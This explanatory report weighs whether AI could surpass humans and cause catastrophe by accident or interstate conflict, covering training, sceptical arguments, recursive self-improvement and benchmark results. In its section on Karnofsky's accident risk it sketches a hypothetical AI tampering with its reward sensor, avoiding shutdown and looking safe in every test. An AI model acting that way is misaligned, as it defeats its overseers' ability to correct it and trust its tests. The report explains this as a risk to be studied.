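# Could AI outperform humans, and could severe harm come by accident or through conflict between states?

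## The three claims and where they come from

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often make three claims together. The first is that machines could come to outperform humans at many or nearly all intellectual tasks. The second is that such machines could cause a catastrophe by accident, by doing something their makers did not intend. The third is that they could cause a catastrophe through conflict between states, by making war more likely or more destructive, even if every machine works as designed.

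In this report, a severe risk is the risk of a global catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A failure in a hospital's software or the loss of a whole trade's work to automation can do terrible harm, but neither is close to severe in this sense. Severe harm could come by accident, if AI systems behave in ways their makers and operators did not intend. It could also come from deliberate choices to build or use AI for advantage over rivals, especially between states, even if nobody wanted a disaster.

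### From data to model to agent

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out rules for what they should do. A model is a network of simple calculating units in many layers, and each connection between two units has an adjustable strength called a weight. To train the model, developers run examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the right one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages, pretraining and post-training.

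In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, largely from across the internet. A model trained on text usually learns to predict what comes next in a passage. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well, it has to learn some chemistry. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

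Post-training prepares the model for use. The technique most relevant to the argument about accidents is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This score, called the reward, can come from people who judge which answers they prefer, or from an automatic check on, say, mathematics or computer code. The reward is a number in the training calculation, and nothing requires the model to want it. Developers choose what to reward and then have to test what behaviour results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work through a problem in written steps before they answer.

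A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. On its own, it only turns an input into an output. Developers make it into an agent by adding software that gives it memory and tools, such as a browser or a terminal, and runs it repeatedly so that it can pursue a task over many steps. An agent's mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's bad sentence, which a person can ignore. For example, an agent may delete a database when nobody is watching closely enough to step in.

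Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its makers intended. A system has a goal in this sense if its behaviour steers toward some result across many situations, as a chess program's moves steer toward checkmate, even if it has nothing like a wish for that result.

### What "outperforming humans" could mean

The level of ability in question has several names, which don't all mean the same thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does roughly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Daniel Dewey's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) uses the term more loosely, for systems that can do roughly anything a human can do. Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which need only match a typical person in most professions. That standard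 is easier to meet than AGI, so a forecast of one is not a forecast of the other. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the large American funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a term that did not depend on a comparison with human minds. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, as AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify by doing everything human scientists do in developing some world-changing technology, or by doing the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs at about the cost of employing people. Surveillance or autonomous weapons could also qualify if they became powerful enough to drive such a transition. An AI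 that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might transform the world while remaining very bad at many things any adult can do.

### How one funder set accidents beside conflict

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) is an early background study that pairs these claims. Open Philanthropy was then still a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell called the study a shallow overview and thought the coming decades might reach the point where "machines come to outperform humans in many or nearly all intellectual domains", but said that confident forecasts were difficult or impossible.

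The section "Loss of control of advanced agents" retells Bostrom's story of an AI that manages a factory, aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips. In the story, the harm comes from the AI pursuing the wrong goal, not from misunderstanding what people would want.

Open Philanthropy's study also has a section on "Peace, security, and privacy". An advanced system might greatly improve or even automate a country's military strategy, and a rival that merely expected this could upset the balance of nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested to GiveWell that this might be among the most serious and least studied dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy agreed that the organisations most active in the field had not focused on it, and thought it potentially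 as important as loss of control. It did not claim to know which danger was larger, and listed the relative size of misuse and loss of control among its questions for further work.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky sorted the dangers by whether anyone intended harm. Misuse risks arise when a very powerful technology falls into the hands of authoritarians, terrorists or others who would use it to harm people. Accident risks arise when goal-directed systems pursue their assigned goals in effective but unexpected ways. Programmers may have specified something slightly different from what they meant, or the system may fail to detect that its surroundings have changed. He classed unemployment and inequality as "other risks", which Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on because he expected them to be slower, less extreme and less neglected.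 These grantmaking considerations partly explain the argument's focus on misuse and accidents.

His example of an accident begins with a program from the laboratory DeepMind that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement, with the game score as its reward. Within the game, scoring high is much the same as playing well. But a far more capable learner with access to the outside world could alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum, then avoid shutdown for as long as possible. This would be a correct solution to the problem as literally stated. Finding it takes a sophisticated system with plenty of real-world data, so the same system could look safe in every test beforehand.

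Karnofsky did not think a globally catastrophic accident especially likely. He expected people to take precautions, and he expected AI to do good on balance. His case rested on the size of the stakes and on his estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, but highly confident that it would yield at least 1%. The survey by Müller and Bostrom was consistent with his estimate, but he suspected that the researchers had answered without much thought. He gave more weight to long conversations with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were fairly junior researchers and close friends of his, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. The 10% is therefore best taken as a threshold for action by a funder willing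 to bet on unlikely things, and it is only weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

Dewey, who ran the funder's AI programme, divided the risks differently in his 2017 talk. His "misalignment risks" arise when most of humanity's influence over the world flows through AI systems that do not reliably do what their operators want. To show how fragile existing models were, he used a picture of a panda altered so that an image classifier mislabels it. His "strategic risks" concern how the world's most influential actors respond to the prospect of advanced AI. He reasoned that if governments come to believe AI will decide who holds power, they may race one another to build it or start a conflict before a rival pulls ahead.

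A war that two governments stumble into, each afraid of what the other is about to build, is a central case in Dewey's scheme but fits badly in Karnofsky's, because no machine malfunctioned and perhaps nobody set out to do evil. Later writers use "structural risk" for danger that comes from incentives and pressures, with no single person or system at fault. The deliberate route is therefore closer to Dewey's strategic risks than to misuse, which is the use of an AI system by a person or group who intends harm. Dewey's categories overlap too, since he also listed accidents under strategic risks, reasoning that time and money spent on safety are not spent on the race.

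He also acknowledged that the two halves had not developed equally. Machine learning departments already had people with the skills to study misalignment, but he said his organisation did not really know how to build a field for the strategic half or where to find the people.

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the later page on its grants in this area, repeated the 2015 sentence about intellectual domains, including its caveat. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and its wording is now much bolder. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* describes "a strong possibility" that AI systems "will soon outperform humans in nearly all cognitive domains". This wording replaces "it appears possible" with "a strong possibility" and "the coming decades" with "soon", and it drops both "many or" and the warning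 about forecasts. The revision shows that one funder changed its mind, and that funder has backed AI safety work since 2015 and is not a neutral observer. The new wording also doesn't represent everyone there, since Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* carries a note that no institutional view on AI exists and that staff often disagree.

None of the following three sources lists war between states as a separate category of AI risk. The older page listed the dangers as "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects", and Coefficient Giving now lists misuse, loss of control and drastic societal change as the threats to civilisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups its risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

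### Each claim can be false while the others are true

Machines could surpass people at nearly everything without causing a catastrophe. Some of the AI researchers Open Philanthropy consulted thought that making systems useful would also make them aligned, since a system has to do what its operators want to be effective at all. Others saw many open problems with no known way to start on them, and Dewey placed most researchers somewhere in between. The most capable systems may also turn out to be tools that analyse and advise rather than agents that act. GiveWell raised this possibility in 2015, but the spread of agents since then has made it less likely.

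An accident could happen without rivalry between states. If a laboratory with no competitors, in a world at peace, trained the reward-seeking system in Karnofsky's example, the sensor would be just as open to tampering, because the flaw is in the system's design. Competition would make things worse by leading laboratories to take fewer precautions.

AI could contribute to conflict between states without outperforming humans in general. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. An AI that could only find hidden submarines and missile launchers could make a government less confident in that ability. Perfect alignment would not help, because the system would be doing what its owners asked. Ajeya Cotra, one of the staff writers in Open Philanthropy's collection, makes the general point that "aligned" should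 not be a synonym for "good".

Either route would be enough for severe harm, so someone who finds the paperclip story absurd has not answered the worry about deterrence. The combined chance of severe harm by either route is at least as high as the chance by the likelier one.

In practice, the claims still depend on one another to different degrees. GiveWell argued that a catastrophic loss of control would seem to require an AI of extremely broad scope that also works as an agent, choosing actions by their expected consequences. Karnofsky likewise thought that a global accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI. Evidence that machines will stay narrow would therefore seriously weaken the case for accidental harm, but would weaken the case for deliberate harm much less.

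## Why machines could surpass human ability, and the arguments that they cannot

Most arguments that machines could outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work are based on what brains are, how learning works and what software can do that people can't, rather than on how well any particular system performs today. Sceptics may think that no computer could ever do it, that the current way of building AI won't get there, or only that it will take far longer than enthusiasts expect. The second and third objections matter for how worried anyone should be this decade, but only the first, if correct, would make the claim false, and surprisingly few sceptics hold it.

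### Brains show that intelligence is physically possible

The human brain is a physical object that does intellectual work, so physics allows general intelligence. Since it arose naturally from cells, people might be able to build it from something else.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) traces the habit of compiling objections to machine intelligence back to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950. Turing replied to the objections partly by predicting that by 2000 a chatbot would pass what became the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. No chatbot passed by then, which is a good reason to distrust predicted dates but not evidence that a chatbot could never pass.

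The argument from brains shows that some physical thing can think, but not that a digital computer can. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose doubts that a digital computer can do everything a human mind does. He starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks human mathematicians can see truths that a machine following such rules would miss. As Guerzhoy explains, Penrose allows that human thought may be computation in some sense, but not the sort that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, could carry out.

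Penrose's argument, if correct, would mean that digital computers can never fully match human ability. But it assumes that people reliably see what every program must miss, and nobody has shown that. People make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, so Gödel's theorems may not apply to them in the way Penrose needs. Even if he were right, very little legal, scientific or military work depends on unprovable statements of arithmetic, so a machine could still surpass people at nearly all of it. And if brains do use some unusual physics, engineers might one day build machines that use it too.

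### The claimed proof that learning can't get there

A more practical objection is that a machine that matches human thought may be infeasible to build even if it is possible. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle reproduce it. But they claim to prove that building such a machine by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time and other resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough for large cases.

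The proof uses an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real company. She can draw as many perfect examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She only has to find a program, within some limit on length, that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance would, and she doesn't have to succeed every time. The argument is that if Ingenia can't do this, real developers with messy data certainly can't.

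The proof links Ingenia's task to an abstract puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples, each with a yes-or-no label, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to determine which is true, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could feed it the puzzle's samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and answer "perfect" if it beat chance and "chance" if it didn't. That would solve the puzzle quickly, contradicting Hirahara's result, so she has no fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until somebody tests it properly.

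Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a flaw in this proof, and *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof, has since published his reply. A symbol that stands for the pattern of human behaviour in the informal argument stands, in the proof itself, for any pattern that a fast program can generate samples of. Human behaviour is a very special pattern, since a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess and the scenes people respond to have the regular structure of natural images. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Whether the human pattern is among the unlearnable ones remains open.

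He checks this by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs, and the mathematics stays the same. But neural networks have classified ImageNet successfully since 2012. The same proof would even imply that telling bright images from dark ones is intractable.

Repairing the proof looks difficult. Someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for the fact that every learning system favours some patterns over others. The right built-in preferences can make an otherwise hopeless search easy, as they did for image recognition. It wouldn't be enough to find some human behaviour that nobody could learn, such as the output of a person encrypting messages with a secret key, because failing to predict that is uninteresting. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is achievable, only that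 nobody has proved it impossible.

The ImageNet objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Even a repaired proof would have a problem, because it requires Ingenia's program to do what humans do, while the claim at issue is that machines could do better. A chess program that beats every living player often chooses moves no person would think of, so its strength could make it score badly on human-likeness. A proof that nobody can copy a human mind from data would still be striking, but it would leave open whether machines can outperform people at the tasks people care about.

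Evolution gives a further reason to doubt that the problem is intractable. If the world is physical, then a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. Guerzhoy points out that if no physical process could do this tractably, then either P equals NP, meaning that many problems that look hopeless have fast solutions, or humanity is the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Most computer scientists think P does not equal NP. The accident is a lot to assume, even though people would only be around to ask the question if it had happened. But evolution had a whole planet and an enormous amount of time, so its success doesn't show how much computing power a developer would need.

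### Learning beyond human examples

Machines that match people might still not surpass them, especially if they learn mostly from what people have written. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that there is no reason to treat humans as the upper limit of mental ability. (80,000 Hours is a careers advice organisation that encourages people to work on risks from AI, so it isn't a neutral source.) The brain evolved under tight limits on size and energy that a data centre doesn't share, so it is unlikely to be the best possible thinker.

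A learning system can go beyond human examples, at least in chess. The classic example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017. It started with little more than the rules and learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Within hours it played better than any human.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the AlphaZero example is misleading. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares it with self-driving cars, which improve through much the same loop: better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data, which improves the software. Every chess game ends in a clear result, and the only cost of losing a million games is electricity. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of the loop happened on real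 roads, where mistakes hurt people.

Most valuable work is more like driving than chess. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a strategy was good, and a new drug or economic policy has to be tested on people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that societies will rightly refuse to let AI developers scale up such experiments freely.

It is unclear how far self-taught improvement will spread to work without a clear score. Mathematics and programming are in between, since automatic checks can supply the reward. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect rapid gains to come first in such easily checked work, with slower progress in messier fields. Where developers rely on people's ratings instead, human ability again limits the system, but only partly, because people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced themselves.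 A reader who could not write a novel can still tell a great one from a dull one. But ratings will not teach a system to give brilliant answers if the task is so hard that no judge can tell them from plausible wrong ones.

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known neural network researchers, has a different doubt about the method. As Guerzhoy reads LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, human-level language requires a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that can be used to predict what happens next, and language models don't have one. Guerzhoy replies that a large enough neural network could represent such a model, but it's unclear whether it could learn one from text alone. Reinforcement learning already takes models beyond predicting text, but it may not give them the sort of experience LeCun has in mind. LeCun's objection is to the method, and the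 title of his paper suggests that he thinks machine intelligence is possible.

Guerzhoy sorted the best-known arguments against language models by what they are meant to disprove. Surprisingly many were versions of the claim that such models can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. That claim could hold for today's systems but not for their successors.

### Is "superintelligence" a coherent idea?

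Narayanan and Kapoor also attack the idea of superintelligence itself, calling it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They object to the popular picture that puts mice, chimpanzees, humans and future AI on one line of increasing intelligence, because nobody has a good definition of intelligence across species, let alone a single scale for measuring it. They argue for looking instead at power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which humans get mostly from technology. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, and in that sense they are already "superintelligent" compared with those ancestors. They see AI as one more tool of this kind, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

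The objection is a fair criticism of the picture, but the claim that machines could outperform humans doesn't depend on that picture. Comparing humans and machines on each task is enough to assess the claim.

Their comparison between AI and people using AI is more interesting, but chess shows a problem with it. They concede that in a chess team of a person and a machine, the person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The person then contributes nothing, and the team is exactly as good as the machine alone. If the same thing happened in scientific research and military planning, machines would have outperformed humans in every sense that matters here, even though no AI would be better than people assisted by AI.

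The main disagreement is about how many fields are like chess, and Narayanan and Kapoor think few are. They argue that machines win at chess largely through speed, and that most real work doesn't call for fast sequential calculation. In many other fields, they think people already perform close to the limit, because the outcome depends partly on chance, which no amount of thinking can remove. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

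Their predictions could be proved wrong, which is a strength, but the one about persuasion is hard to test. They give little weight to an experiment in which people were persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly, and it would be unethical to persuade subjects to do something truly harmful. Even if both predictions proved correct, that would not settle much about engineering, mathematics or weapons design, where chance matters less and there may be much more room to surpass the best humans.

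Still, they accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They hope people will keep control of capable systems, which is a separate question from whether machines can surpass human ability. Their objection is to the timing, since they expect the effects on the economy to take decades because companies and institutions change slowly. They add that the tasks AI would have to master may keep changing, as people whose work a machine takes over will shift to tasks it can't yet do, some of which don't exist today.

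### What copying and speed would add

Software has some advantages over people even if it is no cleverer. 80,000 Hours mentions that AI workers could process information much faster, coordinate with one another more easily and specialise very quickly. Above all, anyone with the hardware can copy them. Raising and educating an engineer takes more than twenty years, while a copy of a trained model is ready as soon as there are chips to run it on. 80,000 Hours says that anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI engineer might run at once.

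A hypothetical example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a developer trains a model using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The hardware then performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the finished model needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token, and each copy writes 10 tokens per second, which is considerably faster than people talk. Each copy then uses 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the hardware that trained the model could run about 580,000 copies at once.

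The copies wouldn't sleep either, so they could work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. If they worked as well per hour as people do, they would do the work of roughly 2.4 million full-time employees.

The true number would be lower. Every copy needs memory for the text it is working on, and chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they perform fewer useful operations than they do in training. At a tenth of the training rate, there would be 58,000 copies. The developer will also need chips for other work, such as experiments, which leaves fewer to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released.

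More copies don't make up for lower quality, just as half a million mediocre engineers can't replace one brilliant engineer. Copies of the same model are also likely to share the same blind spots, so if one gets something wrong, the other 579,999 may too.

Copies of an AI model can share what they learn in a way people can't. Every medical student has to learn anatomy from scratch, but when a developer retrains a model, all of its copies can have the improvement at once. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would be so fast in practice, because much of what organisations know isn't written down, and firms and patients may refuse to share sensitive data. The learning might then have to happen separately in each industry, or even in each company. They also think that where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool for the fast part and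 stay in control of the overall system.

These are good reasons to expect copying and speed to matter much less in hospitals than on computers. AI research happens mostly on computers, it often produces results within hours or days, and the companies that would run the copies already have the data.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". "Unquestionably" is too strong, because although better machines help with the next improvement, that improvement may be harder to find.

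Once AI does the research, whether progress keeps accelerating by itself depends on how much software capability grows each time the total research effort ever put into AI software doubles. Capability here means how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. If it more than doubles, progress accelerates, and if it less than doubles, the acceleration fades.

Suppose each doubling of total effort makes the software four times as capable, so that the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but with four times the workforce it takes half as long, and the one after that halves the time again. If each doubling instead makes the software only about 1.4 times as capable, the next one still requires twice the work, so it takes about 1.4 times as long. The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

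This simple version assumes that AI does all the research and nobody buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR, work out a version for the present, when AI only helps. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is greater than one:

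- how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort
- how much research effort increases when the models become more capable
- how much more capable the models become when the software becomes more efficient

They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at one. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

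Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic staff who answered a survey reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

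On these numbers, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. But the 15% threshold is uncertain. Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because they measure different things. If the figure were 10 and research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If it were 2.5, the threshold would rise to about 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. The 9% estimate is an average over a period in which the models improved a great deal, and the newest ones probably add more per point than the older ones did. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

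Anthropic and OpenAI report several signs that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI is getting stronger. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions in AI research, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. All of these figures come from companies describing their own products. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and the hundredfold increase reflects OpenAI's willingness to devote computing to AI labour more than what that labour achieves.

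There are also reasons to expect the loop to stall. An AI researcher with a thousand ideas still needs chips to test them. AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost falls by half and then stops falling, however much better the AI gets at that step. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which could look much like the start of an explosion while it lasted.

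Better algorithms may not be much use without more computing power either. Work by Gundlach and colleagues, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that past software gains have mostly helped very large training runs. If that remains true, developers could not exploit a burst of AI-made discoveries until they had enough hardware for such runs. Getting that hardware takes money and permission as well as engineering, and local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Revenue from more capable models can pay for more chips, which support further improvement, but this takes longer than changing the software.

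Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical because of how research communities work. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but they aren't sure that ideas are improving nearly as fast. They cite a study of more than a billion citations across 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. A large volume of competent machine-written research might make this worse. They add that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single moment when self-improvement begins. They don't rule out that AI could speed up research on AI methods without limit.

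It might be hard to notice if AI development became self-amplifying. According to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and development can also be very fast without being self-amplifying. Rapid progress alone therefore isn't enough to show self-amplification. In the model, a whole industry can also become self-amplifying through improvements that companies share, even if no single company is, so a laboratory that measured only itself could miss it.

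Even a real acceleration might not produce machines that outperform humans at nearly everything. The loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think it could run for a while on that narrow skill without making systems much better at work that is hard to check. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. The acceleration could broaden if the system found something with wider uses, such as a way for models to learn new work from very few examples while doing it.

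## What measurements show about AI and human performance

Theory can show that AI might surpass people, but not how close it is. To measure that, researchers give models hard tests, work out how long a task they can finish, and assess whether a client would pay for their work. The results are mixed. By late 2026, the best models had beaten people at puzzles meant to expose what AI can't do, but the best published result on a set of real freelance projects was a success rate of about one in six.

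### Tests that ran out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which now happens quickly. In mid-2023, frontier models did barely better than guessing on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. Since early 2025, many models have outscored human experts on it, according to 80,000 Hours.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is much harder, and its hardest problems are in Tier 4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from earlier in 2026, lists a Tier 4 score of 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro, against 22.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By September 2026, OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had solved nearly all the problems in a version of the tier in which Epoch AI had corrected faulty ones. There is no simple human score for comparison, because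 a mathematician might solve a problem in her own field but make no progress on one from another. Probably no single person could solve them all.

By contrast, the ARC Prize Foundation looks for puzzles that ordinary people can solve and AI can't. ARC-AGI-2, its second series, consists of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. GPT-5.5 took the lead with 85.0% at $1.87 per task, according to *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 84.6% but cost about seven times as much, at $13.62 per task.

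ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories so that Astra could reuse earlier work. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons, but the gap between harnesses is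 at least 35 percentage points at the same setting. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The second harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers her reasoning from one move to the next. The first harness is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it too. With either harness, a score measures a model together with the software around it, so a low score may mean only that the software was poor.

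About 500 members of the public played the games before launch. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to solve the games. Counting only players who finished a level makes the baseline harder to beat, but the players were volunteers who were not selected for skill at puzzles.

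ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks.

An AI model's measured skill can depend heavily on the choice of test. Two hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which alone would suggest it had mastered the skill, but 42.4% on ExploitGym.

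### Measuring ability in human hours

METR measures AI ability in units of human work to address the problem of models reaching the top scores on existing tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its original paper, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the model can work alone. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

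METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

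The curve is logistic, and as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight. It amounts to this formula, in which *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, as it should be.

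For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. AIgazine's *AI models now handle 5-hour software tasks autonomously* gives the same 50% figure. Fitting the curve to these two horizons gives a *k* of about 0.585. The formula then gives a success rate of about 43% for an eight-hour task (*t* = 480 minutes) and about 33% for a 16-hour task.

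The chance of success falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5's success rate is only seven percentage points lower on an eight-hour task than on one of almost five hours. But because the curve falls so slowly, it reaches high reliability only on very short tasks, and would put the model's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, at about seven seconds. That number isn't credible, since Opus 4.5 reliably completed many longer tasks, but it shows why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. METR would need many more short tasks to estimate them, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result.

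The 50% figure was also uncertain, with METR's confidence interval running from just under 2 hours to over 20. If *k* stayed the same, the success rate on an eight-hour task could be from about 31% to 63%. AIgazine's headline that AI models "now handle" five-hour tasks leaves out this uncertainty and the fact that the model would fail half the time.

The wide interval came largely from a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the first set had 170 tasks, only 14 of which took people eight hours or more. The second has 228, including 31 that long. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the first set and 2.3 times with the second.

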